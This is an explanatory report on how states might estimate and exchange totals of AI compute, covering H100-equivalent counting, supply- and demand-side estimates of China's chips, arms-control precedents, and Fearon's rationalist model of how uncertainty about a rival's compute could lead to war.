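# Hidden national AI compute and the case for reporting totals between states

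## Compute, arms control and declarations between states

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run artificial intelligence models. In an aggregate declaration, a state reports how much compute it holds in total, but not where it is, who owns it or what it is used for. The question here is what would change if two rival states, above all the United States and China, exchanged these totals.

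Governments currently have to estimate each other's AI compute, with large gaps in the data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China, and notes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A government that underestimates a rival's compute risks being surprised, while one that overestimates it may rush its own AI programme or even consider preventive action, meaning sabotage or attack to stop the rival before it becomes stronger. States once faced a similar problem with troops and missiles, and they addressed it partly by exchanging numbers. It is uncertain whether this would work for chips, which differ from missiles in several ways, including how they can be counted.

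### Chips, clusters and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known; Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Operators wire thousands of chips together into a cluster and house it in a data center, which supplies power and cooling.

The chips are used both to train AI models and to run them. In training, a developer feeds data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe leading models whose training occupied thousands of chips for weeks. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per answer, but it still matters for a national count because many uses add up. It also matters because, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*,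 models that reason at length can gain new abilities from extra compute at the time of use, without a new training run. Many chips can do both, so an owner can move them from serving customers to training.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. Training runs are measured by the total FLOP they use, and hardware by how many FLOP it can perform per second (FLOP/s). Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips have a combined peak speed of about 20 exaflop/s (20 × 10^18 FLOP/s). At that speed they would complete roughly 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, though real runs reach only part of the peak. A country's compute stock, meaning all the AI compute it holds at a given date, is measured in FLOP/s, so it indicates what the country could train but not what it has trained.

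To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) is to divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second):

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of one chip ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP/s)

Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 teraFLOP/s, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s. A country with 10,000 H100s, 10,000 Trainium2s and 10,000 GB200s would hold 30,000 chips, equivalent to about 41,900 H100s (10,000 + 6,600 + 25,300).

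Peak speed is a convenient but rough measure, because two countries with the same H100e could have quite different machines. US export rules limit a chip's total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed, and separately limit its memory bandwidth. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that bandwidth is limited because a chip that moves data to and from memory faster can train larger models and do so more efficiently.

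### Why governments watch compute

Chips are the easiest to count of the things a country needs to build advanced AI. They are physical objects made in a small number of factories, whereas talented people move and ideas leak. Demand for chips has also grown. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute used to train frontier models rose ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022.

The United States and China already treat total compute as a matter of national standing. In January 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to US customers. The bureau said it wanted to keep the buyer country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's.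 A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), argues that export policy should focus mainly on total compute instead of keeping the chips on sale a generation behind. China's National Data Administration put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 1.59 million petaflop/s (1,590 exaflop/s) at the end of 2025, and Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) presented the figure as a world ranking.

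Compute is, however, an indirect sign of strength. Lamberth and Scharre note that the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. A country with better methods can do more with fewer chips. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, goes further and argues that treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap is a category error. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest as an industrial one over inputs. This is a serious objection to a cap but a weaker one to an exchange of figures, because states competing over inputs want to know how much their rivals have.

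AI's general-purpose character creates a practical difficulty because the same building can serve a bank, an intelligence agency and an army. Daley describes clusters that may carry permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs at once. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), its networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as ride-hailing apps. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes how Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 reportedly used Microsoft servers in the Netherlands to store intercepted phone calls and run an OpenAI model, until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025.

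In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and Iranian state television spoke of their role in supporting the enemy's military. Just Security found no public evidence either way on whether any armed force was using them. If outsiders cannot determine who uses a particular data center, even after an attack, they are unlikely to be able to divide a whole country's compute into civilian and military parts. A declaration covering only "military compute" would be close to worthless, because the owner could reassign civilian chips to military use the next day.

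The Dutch servers also show that a state can draw on compute outside its borders. A hidden reserve is any compute that a state can use and its rivals have not counted, which may be in an unmarked building at home or a rented data hall abroad.

### What arms control consists of

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control broadly, as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. Its best-known form is the numerical limit, as in the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia to build certain weapons but restricted how many each could possess.

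States also use confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust without limiting forces. One type is the exchange of military data. The UN set up a scheme for reporting military expenditure in 1981 and a register of conventional arms in 1991, and European states agreed in the Vienna Document of 1990 to exchange military information every year. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* traces the diplomatic use of the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntary notice and observation of major military activities. The United States and the Soviet Union had already opened their crisis hotline in 1963.

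Puscas sorts these measures into transparency, cooperation and constraint. A declaration of total compute would be a transparency measure, but her list of possible measures for AI does not include one. The list ranges from national strategies and talks between militaries to shared testing practices. For the 2026 US-China talks, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regularly sharing information about risk assessment and mitigation, rather than total compute.

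Inspection is one way to check whether declared numbers are true, but negotiations often stall over it. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit sites, where they could also spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests. The underlying problem is the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance also reveals what an enemy could exploit. Daley takes this idea from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, as do Lamberth and Scharre.

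Alternatively, a state can observe another without its help, using its own satellites and other sensors, which are known as national technical means. The SALT I, SALT II and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties relied on them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to AI by separating methods that need little or no access from those that need the other state's approval.

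A standing institution can do more than the United States or China alone. Uppsala University (2026) compared past regimes and found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as always-on cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that monitored each other directly. A purely bilateral exchange between the two countries would have no such institution, at least at the start.

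### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it declared is true, and complete, meaning that it left nothing out. The IAEA (2013), the UN-linked agency that inspects civil nuclear programmes, says it has the right and obligation to check both under comprehensive safeguards agreements.

Suppose a state declares 800,000 H100e, and inspectors visit every site it names, count the chips and find 800,000. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if another 200,000 are running in a warehouse that the state didn't mention. Inspectors can't find those by counting chips at the named sites.

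For years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on nuclear material at declared facilities. Undeclared material and activities were then discovered at undeclared places in some of the states under full safeguards, according to the agency's safeguards glossary. A programme that began in 1993 led to wider inspection powers in 1997. Even so, according to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, inspectors cannot effectively check whether a state has declared everything without a high level of cooperation from that state.

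The literature on AI verification makes much the same division. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates confirming declared uses of compute from showing that no large undeclared uses exist. The second task looks harder. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. In the warehouse example, the missing chips could be hidden at 20 sites of 10,000 H100e each, near the limit of what satellites can detect.

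A chip balance is another way to check a country's declaration, and it does not require finding any buildings. It adds the chips the country has made and imported, subtracts those it has exported and retired, and compares the result with the number it has declared. A large surplus would suggest that the declaration left chips out, but would not show where they are.

### Four levels of openness

Proposals for openness about compute range from reporting a single number to permanent monitoring. They can be sorted into four levels, from least to most intrusive. The focus here is on the national total, with the other three levels included for comparison.

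| Level | What each state discloses | What a rival must still find out alone |
|---|---|---|
| National total | Its compute stock at a given date | Where the chips are, and who uses them for what |
| List of sites | The location and chip count of each large data center | What the chips are doing |
| Declaration of large training runs | Each planned run above an agreed number of FLOP | What the finished model can do |
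| Cap with monitoring | Enough about chips and their use to show that it is keeping to a limit | Mainly research ideas and methods |

China already publishes something like a national total. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the industry ministry's figure for the end of June 2026, in exaflop/s, but not the arithmetic precision behind it. The figure equals about 1.1 million H100e if the ministry counted 8-bit operations, or about 2.2 million if it counted 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed. An exchange between states would need at least a common unit and a common date, which neither side can establish by publishing on its own. Reporting national totals also has a nuclear precedent. Under guidelines from 1997, a group of states publish annual statements of their civil plutonium holdings.

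A list of sites gives inspectors places to visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a plan to count the chips at each data center and match them to unique identifiers, and rates this as feasible in under a year. But an attacker could also use the list to choose targets. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes large data centers as hard to hide and extremely costly to protect against attack. If they are hard to hide, rival intelligence services probably know about most of the large ones already, so states would mainly be giving up the secrecy of small or disguised sites.

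Declarations of large training runs cover what a state is doing with its compute rather than what it owns. Daley considers a demanding version in which the United States and China declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation and prohibit undeclared or unmonitored runs. Each side could still train what it liked, but it could no longer surprise the other. To check a declaration, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. From these they could learn how fast the other state can mobilise its compute and which facilities do national-security work.

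A cap restricts AI activity as well as exposing it. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), states would gather their AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing or that they were switched off. Gathering them would also make it easier to disable the chips of a state that kept breaking the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Two governments could start reporting national totals without inspectors, but each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services to judge the other's figure.

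## How well outsiders can estimate a country's compute

Outsiders can estimate a country's undeclared compute stock in two ways. The supply-side method adds up the chips that reached the country. The demand-side method estimates how much computation the country's AI services and training runs require, then infers the number of chips from that. Researchers have used public sources to try both methods on China. Their totals range from about 1.1 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents, mostly because they chose to count different things. The uncertainty about smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad is harder to resolve.

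### Chips bought legally

The supply-side count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, adds four quantities:

compute available to China = chips bought legally abroad + chips smuggled in + chips made in China + chips rented abroad

Rented chips belong to someone else, so they are not part of China's compute stock.

Chip companies seldom publish how many units they sell, so analysts start from revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI does this for Nvidia. Epoch splits the company's quarterly revenue from AI hardware among chip models, using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and then divides each share by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive provided a check on the result in late 2025, when he said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or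 $25,000 each. Epoch's breakdown assigned about $126 billion to those chips. At $25,000 each, that would mean 5 million chips, a quarter more than he reported, but at $30,000 each it would mean 4.2 million.

In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90% ranges is about twice the bottom. Epoch is most confident about its estimates for Nvidia. Epoch counts chips once the maker has delivered them, even if nobody has installed them yet, and it does not subtract retired chips. Retirements probably matter little for now, because most of the world's AI chips are only a few years old.

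China's legal purchases are easier to count than most because Nvidia designed several models specifically for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of one such model, the H20. These amount to only 224,000 H100e because an H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. But the H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth and is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, so its H100e figure understates its usefulness. Including earlier Nvidia models and some AMD chips, ChinaTalk estimates total legal purchases at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000.

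Import approval from Beijing could more than double that. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, so the stockpile amounts to roughly 600,000 H100e. Estimates based on Nvidia's sales would already include these chips, but estimates based on arrivals on the mainland would not.

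### Chips made in China

Huawei's Ascend chips account for most of China's domestic production. You et al. found estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranging from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. They suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had previously obtained processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and imported memory. They adopted a figure close to SemiAnalysis's because its work was more detailed, and arrived at 530,000 H100e for the year, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range excludes the Commerce Department's estimate, so it holds only if they were right to rely on SemiAnalysis.

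Memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can finish. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory mounted next to the processor), and US export controls restrict China's access to it. An analyst who counted only the processor dies made in Chinese factories would therefore overestimate the country's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a forecast that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

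The shortage also helps outsiders, who can estimate a ceiling on Huawei's output by dividing the memory available to it by the amount each chip needs. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for the whole industry in its *AI chip components documentation*, where it checks its sales estimates against the supply of memory and other parts. The ceiling for Huawei would be too low, though, if the company had a stockpile of memory that analysts did not know about.

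Huawei is the only Chinese chip designer covered by Epoch's sales data. ChinaTalk adds Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller firms, which together contribute about 200,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates a total of 904,000 H100e for domestic chips, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. It is also unclear whether these chips reach their advertised speeds.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have to divert a chip from its legitimate supply chain and then get it to a buyer in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore estimates the flow of smuggled chips separately at each of these two steps.

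Epoch collected allegations of chip diversion from indictments and press investigations, covering about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could locate only about 86,000.

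Epoch reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment is largely a guess. Epoch assumed that about 25% of diversion is detected, with anything from 10% to 80% plausible, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled H100e, the true total would be 125,000 at an 80% detection rate and 1 million at a 10% rate. Epoch estimated that about 530,000 H100e had been diverted, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

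To estimate resale, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, some selling a few chips at a time and others handling thousands. After allowing for chips that bypass dealers, Epoch estimated about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch averaged two estimates of how much compute smugglers brought into China through 2025 and got a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 660,000. The median would be roughly a third of China's total compute, and the top of the range would be more than half. Averaging made the range narrower than that of either original estimate. But averaging reduces error only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent, and Epoch thinks some of the same chips probably appear in both.

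Other estimates are similar, but they share much of their evidence. An early model from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). ChinaTalk started from that figure and reached 452,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch used parts of the same model for its resale estimate. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

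Trade statistics provide a more independent test. The imports China records from Malaysia should roughly match the exports Malaysia records to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers could produce this pattern by mislabelling servers when they leave Malaysia and declaring them correctly on arrival. They have less reason to lie in China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes mislabelling of this kind, in which servers were declared as electric components.

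If the missing $3.2 billion bought the same mix of hardware as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. That conversion is rough, because not every server contains AI chips. Trade records can also differ without any smuggling. An importing country often records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where they are going next, so a Malaysian server that travels through Singapore may appear in only one country's figures for trade between Malaysia and China. The gap is reasonable evidence that smuggling through Malaysia ran to billions of dollars, but weaker evidence of how many chips were smuggled.

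Searching for individual transactions finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, went through Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. The shipments are worth less than 1% of the Malaysian gap, though C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low.

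If regulators knew where exported chips were, they would not need to guess a detection rate. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses methods of verifying a chip's location to enforce export controls. If these methods worked, they would also improve estimates of China's compute.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips through foreign cloud services without breaking US export rules. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that the rules set no limit on how much a customer may rent, and that providers do not appear to share the amount with the public or even the US government. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms based in China, and none would answer.

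ChinaTalk built its estimate from known projects instead. It assigned a range to each overseas cluster built for a Chinese customer. The largest is an Oracle and ByteDance (TikTok's parent company) cluster in Johor, Malaysia. It added ranges for data centers elsewhere, based on tender documents and news reports, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered clusters. The median was 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is the largest and least certain of the four components in ChinaTalk's estimate.

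Rented chips are also harder to assign to a country. If an American company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to ByteDance, the chip is American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study that counts large clusters directly, warns that a cluster's location does not necessarily show who uses it. Cluster counts are also weak for China because researchers can include only the clusters they can confirm. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds.

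The delay in sending data over long distances probably doesn't prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk thinks it might. Most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the data center, and a developer can send the training data in advance. A more serious limit is that the US government could order American providers to stop serving Chinese customers, so China could not count on this compute in a crisis.

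### Working back from demand

A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, estimates China's compute from its workloads. Corvino and Zakaria worked separately and compared their totals only at the end. Corvino's demand-side calculation has four steps.

1. Chinese AI services need about 237,000 H100e running continuously. This covers chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance.
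2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so these services need about 431,000 H100e installed.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If each training chip works 2,336 hours a year, training needs another 128,000 H100e, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of China's whole fleet is working at any moment, because many chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million H100e.

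The inputs to Corvino's estimate vary in quality. To estimate training compute, he started from the chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for one model, raised them by half because he suspected underreporting, and extrapolated to other laboratories. He estimated business use at 40% of the American level. He was least confident about the 45,000 H100e he allowed for surveillance, military-related and industrial systems, and noted that military use leaves almost no public trace. This method would therefore miss a large, concealed military programme.

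Corvino's last step, which divides 558,000 H100e by the share of chips working at a given moment, affects the result most. He uses a share of 20%. A share of 30% would give a fleet of 1.9 million H100e, and 10% would give 5.6 million. The step also appears to count idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for users or for the next training run. On his own figures, the chips actually working amount to 237,000 H100e for services plus an average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that sum by 20% gives a fleet of about 1.4 million, half his published total.

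Corvino also projected the fleet to the end of 2026. China would need about 5 million H100e if the work of running models doubled, 11 million if it grew fivefold, and 22 million if it grew tenfold, which he thinks unlikely. These are forecasts of demand, much of which may go unmet because Huawei is short of memory and the H200s are held up in Hong Kong.

### Comparing the totals

ChinaTalk's supply-side total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million (the demand-side article quotes it as about 2.7 million). Zakaria took the match between the supply-side and demand-side totals as a sign that both may be roughly right. Corvino cautioned that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

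The match between the two estimates is weak evidence. Both ranges are so wide that the central figures could easily have been a million or more apart. The supply-side total also includes chips rented abroad, which make up about a third of it, whereas the last step of Corvino's demand-side estimate is supposed to give all the chips China has purchased. Without rentals, the supply-side figure falls to 1.8 million. If the demand-side figure should be closer to 1.4 million, the two are still fairly close, but they no longer agree on 2.8 million.

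Epoch's figure for China, roughly 1.1 million H100e, looks much lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the global total at over 15 million, and Epoch's estimate later reached about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of that at the end of 2025. Epoch divided the world's chips among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers. The Chinese share includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but excludes smuggled and rented ones.

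Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates roughly agree once they count the same things. Adding Epoch's own median for smuggling raises the 1.1 million to about 1.8 million. Adding chips from the smaller Chinese designers brings the total to about 2 million, and adding ChinaTalk's estimate for rentals brings it to 3 million. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because ChinaTalk took many of its figures for legal purchases and for Huawei from Epoch.

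In October 2026 Epoch published another estimate, based on customs records. By this estimate, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. China's share is about twice what it is when compute is counted by owner. One likely reason is that smuggled chips can appear in customs records when the importer declares them on arrival, as the Malaysian figures suggest.

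These totals quickly go out of date. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs, the company's own chips, reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is nearly twice Epoch's estimate of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

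### The United States is hard to count too

The US government, unlike China's, does not publish a national total for AI compute. Private companies own most American compute. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Some of their data centers are abroad and some of their customers are foreign, so even a perfect count of what they own would not give a national total.

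Google has the most, at around 5 million H100e. Nearly 4 million of that is in TPUs, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, so You and colleagues start from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. They estimate how much of that revenue comes from Google, then divide that amount by an estimated price per chip, which they build up from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. An error at any step carries through to the count.

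Estimates for individual AI developers are even less certain, because developers often rent their chips or share them with a parent company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind was using 1.58 million H100e in December 2025, with a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million. The estimate is uncertain mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The range spans 1.5 million H100e, which is more than Epoch's estimate of the total owned by Chinese companies. OpenAI's compute is somewhat easier to estimate because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet. Epoch's range for OpenAI is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e.

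An analyst in Beijing estimating American compute has better public material than one in Washington estimating Chinese compute. American chip and cloud companies report revenue and spending to investors every quarter, and smuggled chips are not a significant part of the American total. But the United States has so much more compute that a small percentage error in its total can amount to more chips than a large percentage error in China's.

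The table gives the main estimates in H100e, nearly all for the end of 2025. For rented chips, the most useful step would be to require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, a rule that the Biden administration proposed in January 2024 and ChinaTalk favours.

| Component | Central estimate | 90% range | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: legal foreign purchases (ChinaTalk) | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales by model and country from Nvidia and AMD |
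| China: domestic chips (ChinaTalk) | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Chinese company filings, memory supply data and independent speed tests |
| China: smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Verified locations for exported chips |
| China: chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Customer identification by cloud companies |
| China: supply-side total (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Better data on smuggling and rentals |
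| China: demand-side total (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 1.9–5.6 million (author's low and high cases) | Measurements of how many chips are in use at a time |
| US: Google's TPUs (Epoch AI) | Nearly 4 million | 3.1–4.5 million | Unit numbers from Google or Broadcom |
| US: Google DeepMind's use (Epoch AI) | 1.58 million | 1.0–2.5 million | Google's internal division of its chips |
| US: OpenAI's use (Epoch AI) | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | The mix of chips behind its disclosed power use |

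## How uncertainty about a rival's compute leads to miscalculation

Uncertainty about a rival's compute matters for peace only if it could lead a government to do something it would not do with better figures. Political scientists have a standard explanation of how this can happen, and the United States made a well-documented error of this kind about Soviet missiles. But some reasons for attacking a rival would remain even if each side knew the other's exact figures.

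### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight even though war is costly for both sides. Two states that know roughly how a war would end should be able to agree on a similar outcome without fighting.

He gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each (0.5 × 100 − 20). Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $31 and $69 or $50 each.

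The general version expresses everything as a share of what is at stake. If state A would win a war with probability w, and fighting would cost the two states c_A and c_B, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between these limits:

w − c_A < A's share < w + c_B

Fearon argues that because war harms both sides, there is always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. He assumes that the states can divide whatever they are disputing and that they do not seek risk.

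Two states may have no deal that both prefer to war if they disagree about who would win. Suppose they dispute $100, which the winner of a war would take, and war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Even if each rates its own chances at just over 70%, no deal is possible, because each wants more than $50.

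Fearon argues that rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement means at least one side knows something the other does not. That side could share what it knows, but governments have reasons to mislead each other. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a rival or win concessions. It may also hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise or to avoid looking like the aggressor.

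The 1904 war between Russia and Japan is one of his examples. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved over the previous decade. They would have accepted a compromise but could not persuade the Russians to agree to one. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their army, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

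Fearon's model also shows why an announcement conveys little if a weak state can make it as easily as a strong one. Suppose state A would demand less if state B claimed to be strong. B would then make the claim whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing. A declaration of total compute that nobody could check would convey little for the same reason. Fearon notes that states can make their statements more believable through actions that a weaker or less resolved state might avoid, such as mobilising troops, but these actions can also increase the risk of war.

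Even a serious disagreement about strength does not make war certain. Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Misjudging a rival's compute could therefore make conflict more likely without making it predictable.

### The problem that better data does not solve

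Fearon's second explanation, which he calls a commitment problem, applies even when both sides have the same accurate information. A state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its future strength, because no higher authority could enforce the promise.

Some invented numbers illustrate his model. State A's chance of winning a war against state B is 30% this year, but it will rise to 60% next year and stay there. The thing they are disputing is worth 1 unit a year, and each year is worth 90% as much as the year before, so owning all of it forever is worth 10 units. A war would cost B 2 units.

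- If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5.
- If B waits, the most A can offer this year is everything, which is worth 1. From next year, A can push B down to what B would get by fighting then, which is 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. That is worth 1.8 today, so waiting gives B at most 2.8.

B therefore attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, although neither side has misjudged anything. Accurate figures would not remove this motive, and they could make A's rise easier to see.

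*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. It treats the commitment problem as the more serious one. The first country to build such a system might become so powerful that no outside pressure could hold it to its earlier promises. Its rivals would therefore have reason to attack before the system was built, even if they believed the country's current leaders meant well.

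The post also notes that outsiders can estimate data center capacity from satellite images and public sources much more easily than they can learn what the chips are running. Exchanging compute totals would therefore address only part of the information problem, and it would not address the commitment problem.

### How a wider estimate can change a decision

Uncertainty can also change what a government does without any change in its best guess. Suppose a government believes that a rival with more than 5 million H100e could gain a permanent lead. It values that loss at L = 100, and the cost of acting first, including any retaliation, at C = 20. If p is the chance that the rival's stock exceeds 5 million, the government acts when:

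p × L > C

With these values, it acts when p is above 20%.

The government's analysts put the rival's stock at 2.5 million, with even odds that the true figure is higher or lower. They use a lognormal distribution, which treats errors as ratios: the stock is as likely to be more than double the best guess as less than half of it. If their 90% range extends a factor of f either way, then:

p = 1 − Φ(1.645 × ln 2 ÷ ln f)

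Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ln 2 appears because 5 million is twice the best guess.

| 90% range around 2.5 million H100e | Factor either way | p | p × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7–3.8 million | 1.5 | 0.2% | 0.2 | Wait |
| 0.8–7.5 million | 3 | 15% | 15 | Wait |
| 0.5–12.5 million | 5 | 24% | 24 | Act |

The best guess is the same in all three rows, and only the uncertainty differs. The decision changes when the factor reaches about 3.9.

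ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate for China is more precise than that. The top of its 90% range is 4.8 million H100e, which implies less than a 5% chance that the total exceeds 5 million. A government using that estimate would wait. However, a published range reflects only the errors its analysts thought of, and an intelligence agency worried about a hidden reserve might use a much wider one.

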